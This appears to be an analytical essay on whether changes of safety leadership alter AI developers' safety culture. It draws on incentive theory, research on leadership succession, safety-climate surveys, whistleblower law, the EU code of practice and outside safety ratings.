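At the best choice, a little more of either effort brings in exactly as much as it costs. For speed this means p = s + g·c, and for care q = c + g·s. Rearranging the second equation gives c = q − g·s, and putting that into the first gives p = s + g·q − g²·s. Solving for s, and doing the same for c, gives:

s = (p − gq)/(1 − g²)

c = (q − gp)/(1 − g²)

These formulas hold when g is between −1 and 1 and neither gives a negative answer. If q is no more than g times p, staff put no effort into care. The table starts with p = 1, q = 0.6 and g = 0.5, then varies the rewards or g.

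| Case | p | q | g | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Higher reward for care | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Higher reward for speed | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Higher rewards for both | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Care gets in the way less | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

In the model, raising the reward for care by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, triples the care staff take and reduces speed somewhat. If a new safety leader leaves q alone and p and g also stay the same, the outcome doesn't change, because the equations have no term for who holds the post.

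The third and fourth cases are more worrying for a new leader. If a listing or a rival's launch raises the reward for speed from 1 to 1.2, care drops to zero even though nobody has cut the reward for it. If the new leader gets q raised from 0.6 to 0.7 at the same time, care ends up where it started. The leader has then prevented care from falling to zero, but an outsider might see no change and conclude that the leader achieved nothing.

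The last case suggests that a leader can also help by introducing better tools, such as automatic tests that run while engineers do other things. These reduce g, and care then triples with almost no loss of speed. Mark Chen's argument for moving safety under research makes most sense as a claim about g. Anthropic goes further in its prospectus, quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, by describing capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. Taken literally, that would make g negative, so rewarding speed would also produce more care. This may be true of some research, but it is hard to believe of the last week before a launch, when the same people have to choose between another round of tests and shipping.

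Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the first job don't draw effort away from the second. This favours a separate safety team and counts against putting one executive in charge of both research and safety. But the result assumes that the employer can separate the tasks, and training engineers can't hand off the job of noticing odd behaviour in the models they work on.

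A rule can replace a reward. If nobody can release a model before a test finishes, nobody gains by skipping the test, and the company has less need to measure how careful people are. In this respect, a safety leader who gets a binding rule adopted may do more than one who gets a bonus scheme.

### Where the model falls short

The small version assumes that staff value only what the company gives them. But many people join safety teams because they are afraid of what AI might do, and some engineers elsewhere share that fear. If staff also value each unit of care at v, they act as though the reward were q + v. Without spending anything, a leader who raises v by 0.2 then has the same effect as a company that raises q from 0.6 to 0.8.

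Anthropic appears to think that people matter in this way. It warns in its prospectus that competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff or very fast growth could undermine its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in such documents, so this is only weak evidence. But the company has grown fast, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Most of them joined after it had outgrown the size at which its founders formed its habits.

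A leader can also make care easier to observe. In the full 1991 model, the employer sees only a noisy signal of effort, and staff dislike pay that depends on luck, so rewarding a badly measured task is expensive. If a new head of safety had a second team retest a sample of models without seeing the first team's results, managers could tell thorough testers from lazy ones, and raising q would be less expensive. But the teachers' problem could return on a smaller scale, because if managers start counting tests, staff will run a lot of easy ones.

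The model also describes a single choice and leaves out memory of earlier events. An engineer who saw a colleague raise a warning and then suffer career damage will remember it even after the head of safety has changed several times.

### Pay for safety

The most direct way to raise q would be to pay people for safety results. BP changed its bonuses with this aim after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, but no leading AI developer appears to have published such a scheme for AI safety.

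The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that most of its executives' target pay is equity that vests over time. Some awards made in 2026 also depended on the company listing its shares. This is the only performance condition reported, and it is unrelated to safety. It doesn't prove that the board valued the listing above safety, because private companies often attach such a condition to stock awards, partly for tax reasons.

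Anthropic could fairly easily add a safety condition to executive pay. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the board committee that oversees that pay, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Responsible Scaling Officer could suggest the condition to them but could not impose it.

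Microsoft, which builds its own AI models, has gone furthest in tying executive pay to security, but for cybersecurity rather than AI safety. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that, starting that July, one third of the individual-performance part of top executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. The board's pay committee judges each executive's performance. Microsoft made the change after foreign hackers had repeatedly broken into its systems, and it may have changed the terms since. Doing the same for AI safety would be harder because the committee would have to score disasters that hadn't happened, whereas a break-in is at least a definite event.

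### The price of speaking up

People also need to be able to say something is wrong without losing a large sum of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

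The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox within days of the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

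Few other incentives at an AI developer have changed so quickly in public view. Press attention, helped by anger among staff, brought about the change. The departure of two safety leaders may have made the story bigger, but their successors had no part in writing the old terms or withdrawing them.

Unvested equity would still discourage a new head of safety from opposing a launch, since people who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested equity too. At Anthropic, part of the co-founders' and chief financial officer's equity vests early in certain cases of dismissal. A developer could offer its head of safety the same terms, so that they have less to lose by objecting. This would probably cost very little compared with what these companies already spend on equity.

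California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. Developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

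This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. It is also poorly suited to David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI, since "the culture is reckless" is not a specific danger. A reorganisation might change who is covered, by moving people into or out of jobs that include managing risk.

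Legal rights help only if staff trust them. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, saw OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 as a warning against letting AI companies police themselves (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The state rules may not last, because a federal bill that Anthropic circulated that autumn would, according to Wiblin, cancel most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, and it is unclear whether California's whistleblower protections would survive.

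## How much do new leaders change organisations?

Sociologists and economists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly by studying plant managers, baseball managers and chief executives.

### A new manager at a gypsum plant

*Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (Gouldner, 1954) follows one succession at an American plant that mined gypsum and made it into wallboard. For years, a manager known in the book as Old Doug had run the plant leniently. Supervisors overlooked minor offences and let workers take wallboard for home repairs, and the workers responded with cooperation and loyalty. Gouldner called this the "indulgency pattern".

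Old Doug died in 1948, and senior management sent Vincent Peele to replace him and raise production. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* describes Peele as strict and insecure. Gouldner traced much of the strictness to Peele's position. Doug had known the foremen for years, so he could ask for favours and hear about trouble early. Peele had no such ties, and Doug's old allies kept comparing the two. Peele couldn't tell whether the foremen would carry out his wishes, so he enforced neglected rules, added new ones, supervised people closely and promoted men who owed their jobs to him.

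Many workers resented this and put in less effort. The miners, who relied on one another in dangerous conditions underground, largely ignored the new discipline. In 1950 workers at the plant walked out without their union's approval.

The workers didn't resist every rule. Gouldner distinguished three patterns. In a "mock" bureaucracy, managers don't enforce a rule and workers don't obey it. The plant's smoking ban, which came from the insurers, followed this pattern except when an inspector visited. In a "punishment-centred" bureaucracy, managers try to enforce a rule and workers resist, as they did with Peele's crackdown on absence. In a "representative" bureaucracy, managers enforce a rule and workers obey it because both think it worthwhile. Gouldner's main example was the plant's safety programme.

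Peele did change how people worked, but he also arrived with orders to raise production. A gentler man with the same orders might have done much the same. A new head of safety at an AI developer could easily be in a similar position. If colleagues don't trust the new head, the obvious tools are forms, sign-offs and mandatory reviews, and engineers who see no point in these will look for ways round them.

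### Improvement, disruption or ritual

Baseball offered researchers many more successions to study and a public record of the results. *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness* (Grusky, 1963) compared how often 16 professional teams changed managers with where they finished in the league. Teams that changed managers more often tended to finish lower, with a correlation of −0.40 for 1921–41 and −0.60 for 1951–58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. All eight teams that began changing managers much more often in the later period fell in the standings, while the two that changed them less often rose.

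The common-sense explanation is that owners sack managers because their teams are losing. If they choose well, the next manager is better and the team improves. This would produce Grusky's correlation even if every change of manager helped, because bad teams would still change managers most often.

Grusky argued that sacking a manager is a cause of losing as well as a result of it. In his account, poor results drive away spectators and money, which puts pressure on the owner to replace the manager. The new manager brings new policies and coaches and upsets the informal relationships among the players. Morale falls and the team loses more games, which puts the owner under pressure again. Players who expect the manager to be replaced soon also feel freer to challenge him.

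William Gamson and Norman Scotch gave a third explanation in *Scapegoating in Baseball* (1964). They thought a manager affected results much less than the quality of the players, whom other people recruited. The owner can't replace a whole team in midseason, so he sacks the manager to show the fans he is doing something. On this view, performance shouldn't change much either way. Grusky had already described a case that fits. The owner of the Boston Red Sox gave in to public criticism and replaced his friend Mike Higgins as manager, but kept him at the club as a "troubleshooter". The team still did poorly under the next manager, so the owner rehired Higgins.

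Research on baseball never settled the dispute. *Managerial Succession and Team Effectiveness*, a study of Japanese teams from 1950 to 1975, found little sign of the negative relationship Grusky had reported between managerial turnover and team performance. The strongest pattern in its results was regression to the mean. In America, ownership also complicated the comparison. The Philadelphia Athletics finished in the lower half of the league year after year between the wars but kept their manager, Connie Mack, because he owned part of the club.

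An earlier laboratory experiment by Donald Trow may be more relevant to AI developers. As Grusky recounts, Trow found no consistent relationship between a group's average rate of succession and its long-run performance, but groups did worse when several successions came close together. The successor's ability also had a large effect. OpenAI's safety teams went through several changes of leader and structure in 2024 and again in 2026. If Trow's result carries over, the close timing of these changes may have somewhat harmed the teams' performance even where the successors were good. However, Trow studied small groups solving puzzles, which differ greatly from an AI company.

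The scapegoating explanation fits AI developers well, because a company can announce a new safety chief within days of an incident, long before it could rebuild its testing. It also takes outsiders longer to judge a new safety chief than it took baseball fans to judge a new manager, whose wins and losses were visible within weeks.

### Dividing up the variation

In *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor studied the results of 167 large American companies in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. They estimated how much of the variation in these results was associated with the year, the industry, the company and finally the leader. This method is called variance decomposition or variance partitioning.

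It adds up squared distances from an average. Suppose company A changes its leader after two years and company B keeps the same one throughout. Their profit margins, in per cent, are as follows.

| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The eight figures average 6, and the squares of their distances from 6 add up to 48, the total variation. Company A averages 8 and company B averages 4, each 2 away from 6. With four years of figures for each company, the difference between the companies accounts for 8 × 2² = 32 of the 48. The other 16 come from A's decline when its leader changed, so leaders account for a third of the variation.

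But Lieberson and O'Connor removed the effect of the year before estimating the effect of leaders. The two companies' average margin fell from 7 to 5 after the second year, which accounts for 8 of the remaining 16. That leaves 8, or a sixth of the total, for leaders. Half of what looked like the leader's effect is now attributed to a bad couple of years for business. Company B's leader gets no credit or blame, because nobody can separate the effect of a leader who never changes from the effect of the company.

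Lieberson and O'Connor attributed 14.5% of the variation in profit margins to leaders, compared with about 6.5% for sales and 7.5% for net earnings. Because a year's profits may reflect earlier decisions, they also matched leaders with results three years later. The leaders' share of the variation in profit margins then roughly doubled, to a little over 30%. A study that covers only the first year after a succession could therefore miss much of its effect.

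Many people read these results as evidence that leaders matter little, but Thomas (1988) read them as evidence that leaders do matter, and supported his case with data on large British retailers. His reading has some merit, because leaders accounted for nearly a third of the variation in margins that remained after year, industry and company had accounted for 52.9%.

Later estimates vary widely. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists American estimates from 8.7% to 31.6%, mostly between 10% and 20%. The CEO's share seems to have grown over time. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) applies the same method to 1,015 companies over 60 years. The table compares its results for profit margins with Lieberson and O'Connor's.

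| Share of variation in profit margins (%) | Lieberson and O'Connor, 1946–65 | Quigley and Hambrick, 1950–69 | Quigley and Hambrick, 1970–89 | Quigley and Hambrick, 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Industry | 28.5 | 38.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Company | 22.6 | 41.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Leader | 14.5 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Unexplained | 32.6 | 12.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

The first two columns cover nearly the same years, but the effect attributed to leaders is more than three times as large in one as in the other. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted leaders. Few companies had a "chief executive officer" before the mid-1970s, so Lieberson and O'Connor recorded a new leader whenever either the president or the chairman changed. Quigley and Hambrick searched newspapers and company filings to find out who was really in charge.

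Counting too many leaders inflates their apparent effect, because some of the variation in results will line up with changes of leader by chance. If 100 companies each had 20 years of random results and a new leader every five years, some leaders would still have better spells than others. Leaders would appear to account for roughly 15% of the variation, which is the number of leaders minus the number of companies, divided by the number of results, or (400 − 100)/2,000. Markus Fitza made this criticism in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014). Leaders accounted for about 18% of the variation in real profits, and still accounted for about 14% when Fitza replaced the profits with random numbers. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 with a method that gives less weight to averages based on few years, and put the leader's share at about 22%.

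The method can also understate a leader's effect. A chief executive who rescues a company raises its long-run average, and the standard calculation treats that average as part of the circumstances the executive faced. Hambrick and Quigley point out that this makes Louis Gerstner, widely credited with saving IBM, look like a poor chief executive. When they instead compared each leader's results with the company's condition when the leader took over and with competitors' results during the leader's tenure, the leader's share rose to 38.5%.

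Estimates this sensitive to method can't show how much a particular succession will matter. They also measure profit, and a leader could change how thousands of people work without affecting profit much. This is a serious gap when assessing safety leaders, because their best result is often preventing a disaster.

### Following managers between companies

Another way to separate leaders from companies is to watch what happens when a leader moves. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked about 500 senior managers who each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. They looked at what these companies did as well as what they earned, using this equation:

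y = α + γ + βX + λ(chief executive) + λ(finance chief) + λ(other executives) + ε

Here y is an outcome such as the number of acquisitions a company makes in a year. The terms α and γ account for what is typical of that year and that company, respectively, βX adjusts for changing circumstances such as cash flow, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each λ is a manager's personal effect, which follows them from one employer to the next.

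With the personal effects added, the equation explained more of the variation, by over four percentage points on average. For acquisitions, the share explained rose from 25% to 36%. Managers also affected performance. One in the top quarter raised return on assets by about three percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

These managers may just have joined companies that were about to change anyway. To check, Bertrand and Schoar repeated their analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier. If the company was already moving in the manager's direction, the false dates should have worked nearly as well as the true ones, but they didn't. For example, when a manager's first company held unusually large amounts of cash, about three-quarters of the excess reappeared at the second company after the manager arrived, but almost none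 of it was there before.

That is good evidence that policies change when new managers arrive, though it doesn't prove that the managers cause the changes. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that companies don't choose executives at random, and that a board might decide on a new strategy but wait for the new manager before starting it.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to exclude cases where the board chose when to change leaders by studying departures that company performance was unlikely to have caused, such as deaths, illness and ordinary retirements. An earlier version of the paper, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. Asset growth, investment, debt and profitability changed no more than usual after these departures. Fee and colleagues found unusually large policy changes after other departures, including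 dismissals, and the changes were larger when a company probably had more candidates to choose from.

The two teams disagree partly about statistics. Company policies change slowly, so any five consecutive years tend to look alike whoever is in charge, and researchers using standard tests can mistake this similarity for a manager's personal style. Fee and colleagues consider those tests unsuitable for detecting such styles and doubt that managers carry a style from one employer to another.

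The two studies also covered different kinds of succession. Bertrand and Schoar's managers were outsiders picked by boards, presumably sometimes because the board wanted a change. When a chief executive dies or retires on schedule, a satisfied board can look for somebody similar. Both results could therefore be right if leaders differ but mostly produce large changes when the board wants them. In that case, the leader may well be necessary for the change but would not be its only cause.

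Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, give a reason not to rely too much on averages. They examined 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Like Fee and colleagues, they found no significant change in average operating performance. But after the 152 sudden deaths, results varied much more than usual, with some companies doing much better and others much worse. Share prices also varied widely, falling by at least 13% in the days around the announcement in a tenth of these cases and rising by at least 11% in another tenth. These price moves predicted which companies would later improve, so investors weren't simply panicking.

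Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in operating performance when a leader's death followed a known illness. Fee and colleagues combined sudden and expected deaths, which may help explain why they found so little spread. A long illness might give a company time to prepare, though it can also harm the company.

Departures at AI developers are rarely this clean. Sam Altman was already planning changes across OpenAI when he hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026, so any changes that followed would have been partly Altman's doing. A safety leader's scheduled retirement in a quiet year would be a much better test, but such cases are hard to find because the industry is so young.

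### Room to act

In *Managerial Discretion* (1987), Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to resolve the argument by suggesting that leaders matter a great deal in some situations and hardly at all in others, depending on how much latitude they have. They called this latitude discretion and gave it three sources. An industry may allow many workable strategies or only a few. An organisation may be easy to redirect, or its board, size and habits may make it hard to change. Some managers see options that others miss, or are better at persuading people to accept them.

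There is reasonable evidence for the first two. Hambrick and Quigley report that Lieberson and O'Connor found leaders mattered more in soap and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and more in fast-growing industries than in slow ones. Leaders of American companies have far more effect on profits than leaders of Japanese companies, which researchers attribute partly to cultural differences in how freely one person can act. Harvard researchers Noam Wasserman, Nitin Nohria and Bharat Anand treated the availability of resources as one of two main influences on how much a chief executive matters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do CEOs Matter?*

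On this reasoning, the chief executive of a large AI developer should matter a lot, because the industry is growing fast, its technology changes every few months, and investors have supplied enormous sums. The head of safety does not automatically have the same discretion, and may face a fixed launch date and a computing budget set by someone else. A determined chief executive might leave the head of safety with less discretion than a cautious one would. The head of safety's discretion probably varies more between companies than the job title suggests, and it could change while the same person holds the post.

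### Changing a culture, or only its surface

Discretion gives a leader the chance to change things. Edgar Schein, whose three levels of culture appeared earlier, also described how leaders turn such a chance into shared habits. He listed six main "embedding mechanisms":

- what leaders regularly notice, measure and control
- how they react to crises
- how they allocate resources
- what they do themselves, including when they are teaching or coaching
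- how they give out rewards and status
- whom they hire, promote and dismiss

Schein thought staff learn more from what leaders pay attention to and how they react to crises than from speeches. If a research director asks about speed at every meeting but about failed tests only after an accident, staff soon learn to mention speed first. They learn especially fast in a crisis, because they are anxious and watch their leaders closely. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, its staff saw the company accept a costly delay because of a safety finding. Four months later they heard its president, Greg Brockman, make revenue the most important measure. Both events probably taught staff more about the company's priorities than a change in safety leadership, and neither came from the safety function alone.

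Schein called organisation charts, procedures and official statements of values secondary mechanisms. He thought they reinforce a culture when they agree with the primary mechanisms, such as whom leaders promote, and that staff ignore or reinterpret them when they don't. Moving a safety team into the research division is therefore a fairly weak way to change culture by itself. It becomes stronger if the research chief then starts postponing launches and promoting the people who find problems.

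*A Culture of Personality*, in strategy+business, describes a study of more than 1,000 employees of large listed technology companies. Charles O'Reilly of Stanford University and colleagues found that a company's culture tends to reflect its chief executive's personality. This correlation doesn't establish that chief executives shape culture, because a board may pick one who suits the culture the company already has.

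John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. A hospital or company without the usual departments and policies looks irresponsible, and may lose money or public support. But following those policies strictly can get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure visible and let the work go on separately, which produces the decoupling that Ali and colleagues found in technology companies. One of Meyer and Rowan's main examples was American schools, which carefully recorded teachers' qualifications and pupils' grades but seldom checked what happened in the classroom.

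Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought it rests largely on good faith, because people assume their qualified colleagues are doing their jobs and don't look too closely. Inspection threatens decoupling because it could expose the gap between formal rules and actual practice. Gouldner's no-smoking rule is a small example, in which the outsiders the plant had to satisfy were its insurers.

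An AI developer could appoint a respected safety leader to satisfy regulators, investors and nervous customers, and otherwise carry on as before. The leader might be sincere and work hard, but mostly on documents that no one uses when deciding what to release. If the things on Schein's list, such as spending, promotions and reactions to bad news, stay the same after the appointment, the new post is probably decoupled from the work.

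Even an appointment made for show can have consequences, because the person may take the job literally. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where a new principal began enforcing standards that had existed mostly on paper, which Hallett called "recoupling". Peele did something similar at the gypsum plant when he enforced rules that Doug had let slide. At the school, teachers used to running their own classrooms lost their sense of how to do the job well, and many turned against the principal. So conflict after a safety leader arrives may be a sign that something has changed, though it doesn't show that the change is for the better.

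### Below the chief executive

Most of this research is about people with more power than a head of safety. Peele could discipline workers and replace foremen. Chief executives can move budgets, and Hambrick and Quigley note that they have more leeway than the managers below them and can affect the whole company. So even the largest estimates of the leader's share don't directly apply to someone who runs one function.

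*Do CEOs Matter*, a study of Danish companies, suggests that influence can drop sharply outside the top job. Profitability, investment and sales growth fell after chief executives died, but not after board members died. However, board members aren't a close match for a head of safety, since they usually work part-time and don't manage staff.

Finance chiefs are a closer comparison to safety leaders, because they run one function and answer to the chief executive. Bertrand and Schoar found that finance chiefs clearly affected interest coverage, which compares a company's earnings with the interest it owes. Adding chief executives' personal effects to the equation did not increase the share of variation in interest coverage that it explained. Adding those of finance chiefs and other executives raised that share from 31% to 41%, and finance chiefs had the strongest effects. Finance chiefs had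 no detectable effect on operating cash flow, a measure of how well the whole business was running.

A head of safety may similarly have a visible effect on which tests the safety teams run, but much less on how the training teams work. However, a finance chief usually has a large say in how much the company borrows, while OpenAI's head of safety can only recommend delaying a model.

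## How can one tell whether a safety culture has changed?

Anyone who wants to know whether an AI developer's safety culture has changed has to ask the staff, look for records of what they did, or rely on outside inspectors. Developers publish nothing about their safety culture comparable to financial accounts, which follow fixed rules, appear every year, and let researchers look for a finance chief's influence.

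### Asking the staff

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-question survey of "safety climate", meaning workers' shared perceptions of how much safety matters where they work. He tested it at 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers at the same company tended to agree with one another, and inspectors tended to consider safety programmes more effective at companies with higher scores. Climate is easier to measure than culture in Edgar Schein's sense, because people can report what they perceive but not assumptions they no longer notice.

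*A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals* lists the eight topics in Zohar's survey, including managers' attitudes, the status of the safety officer, the effect of the required pace of work on safety, and whether working safely helps people get promoted. An AI developer could use most of these with little change. If the score for the safety officer's status rose under a new head of safety but the scores for promotion and pace stayed low, the new head would probably have impressed staff without changing the company's culture.

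Safety climate scores predict accidents, but not very well. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, combined the results of many earlier studies and found that the correlation with accidents and injuries was −0.14 for individual workers' perceptions and −0.39 for a group's shared perceptions. Squaring these correlations shows that climate accounts for about 2% and 15% of the variation.

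The direction of causation is also uncertain. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. A bad accident may lower employees' opinion of the company, and that opinion may recover as memories fade. A leader appointed after the accident could easily get credit for the recovery.

Zohar and a colleague later ran an experiment that gives better evidence of causation. Workers reported what their supervisors had said in their latest conversation, and for 12 weeks some supervisors received feedback based on these reports. Safety climate, teamwork and independently measured audit scores changed significantly in the groups whose supervisors got feedback, while only safety behaviour changed in the comparison groups. So climate can change within months when existing managers talk differently to their staff.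 Without the comparison groups, the researchers might have credited the feedback with all of the change in behaviour.

Company-wide averages can hide differences between work groups. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that the company's overall climate affected behaviour only through the climate within each work group, and that groups in the same company differed because supervisors had discretion. A survey at an AI developer should therefore report the training and product teams separately from the safety teams, who probably see the most of a new safety leader.

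Departures can also distort a survey. Suppose 60 of 100 employees say they can raise safety concerns without fear. If 20 of the other 40 resign, the share rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), though nobody has changed their mind. This is a danger after a respected safety leader leaves, because the most worried colleagues may leave too.

### Records of what people did

Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems, but they need careful reading. A company that delays many launches, for example, may be cautious, or it may keep discovering problems too late. If safety staff join a project early enough to change its design, they may never need to delay it. A more useful measure than the number of delays would be how often a bad test result led to a delay or a change in the product.

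The share of alerts that staff investigate can also rise without them doing any more work. If monitoring software produces 100 alerts a month and staff investigate 50, making the software less sensitive so that it produces only 50 could raise the share from half to 100%. To interpret this share, an outsider would need to know the number of alerts, the settings that produced them and what happened after each investigation.

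The time allowed for testing is easier to define, for example as the number of days between the final version of a model and its launch. But automated tests get faster every year, so a shorter period doesn't always mean less testing. The order of events may reveal more. If managers announce launch dates before the tests finish and never change them because of the results, the tests probably have little influence on launches.

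Outsiders rarely see such records. One exception comes from a 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. OpenAI said in the survey that outside testers finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. This gives a rough baseline, and it would be a change in practice if, under a later safety leader, outside testers regularly finished before broad internal use began.

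### Sending in inspectors

Inspectors can read private records and interview staff without managers present, but their inspections can also change how safe a workplace is. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4% at Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had inspected at random, compared with similar workplaces it had not inspected. If a new safety leader arrives at about the same time as the inspectors, it is therefore harder to tell how much of any improvement is due to the leader.

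Staff may also behave well only during the visit, as the workers at Gouldner's gypsum plant did when the insurers' inspector came to check the smoking ban. Good behavior put on for a visitor is harder to keep up during a long stay, which is one attraction of the outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to embed in autumn 2026.

### What the EU code looks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed official description of what a healthy risk culture at an AI developer might look like. The chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties, according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

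Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to define who is responsible for these risks at every level. They can meet this commitment by dividing the work as described in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the text.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run activities that create them, such as the head of research or product |
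| Support and monitoring | A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product |
| Assurance that the system is adequate | A party such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body |

Neither Mia Glaese at OpenAI nor Jared Kaplan at Anthropic appears to be the separate executive described in the third row, because each oversees both safety and research. The companies could still comply by giving the monitoring job to someone else or by showing that another arrangement suits their structure. If either company later moved that job to an executive outside research, that would be a clear structural change that outsiders could look for.

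Signatories also agree that their boards and executives will oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. They promise to promote a healthy risk culture, for which the code gives seven example signs:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
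- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

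A company could produce the sixth sign by sending an annual email. The fourth and fifth are much harder to fake and closer to staff's daily work. The code treats all seven as examples, so a company doesn't have to demonstrate each of them. Developers send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The public might therefore not learn how well a signatory surveyed its staff or what the survey found.

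### How far outside ratings reach

The broadest recent rating of AI developers is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

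The index's graders saw companies' own policies, results from outside safety tests, press reports of incidents, and records of disputes with employees. This helped them notice some gaps between policy and practice. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored fairly well, but the graders marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former director from criticising it.

Five of the nine companies also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The institute could not verify the answers, so OpenAI may have been further behind or just more candid. The institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

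The institute's section on reporting culture shows how little outsiders know about it. As a benchmark, the institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But it has no such survey results for the nine companies, and its evidence consists mainly of public disputes, leaks and dismissals. All nine also scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, which would include tracking the outcomes of reports and any retaliation.

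The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's drop from C+ in the previous edition can't be a result of Johannes Heidecke's departure in July. The institute had also added two indicators and one new panel member since that edition, and either could affect a grade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose, had a similar problem. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the researchers, from Stanford and other universities, had changed the criteria and added new companies.

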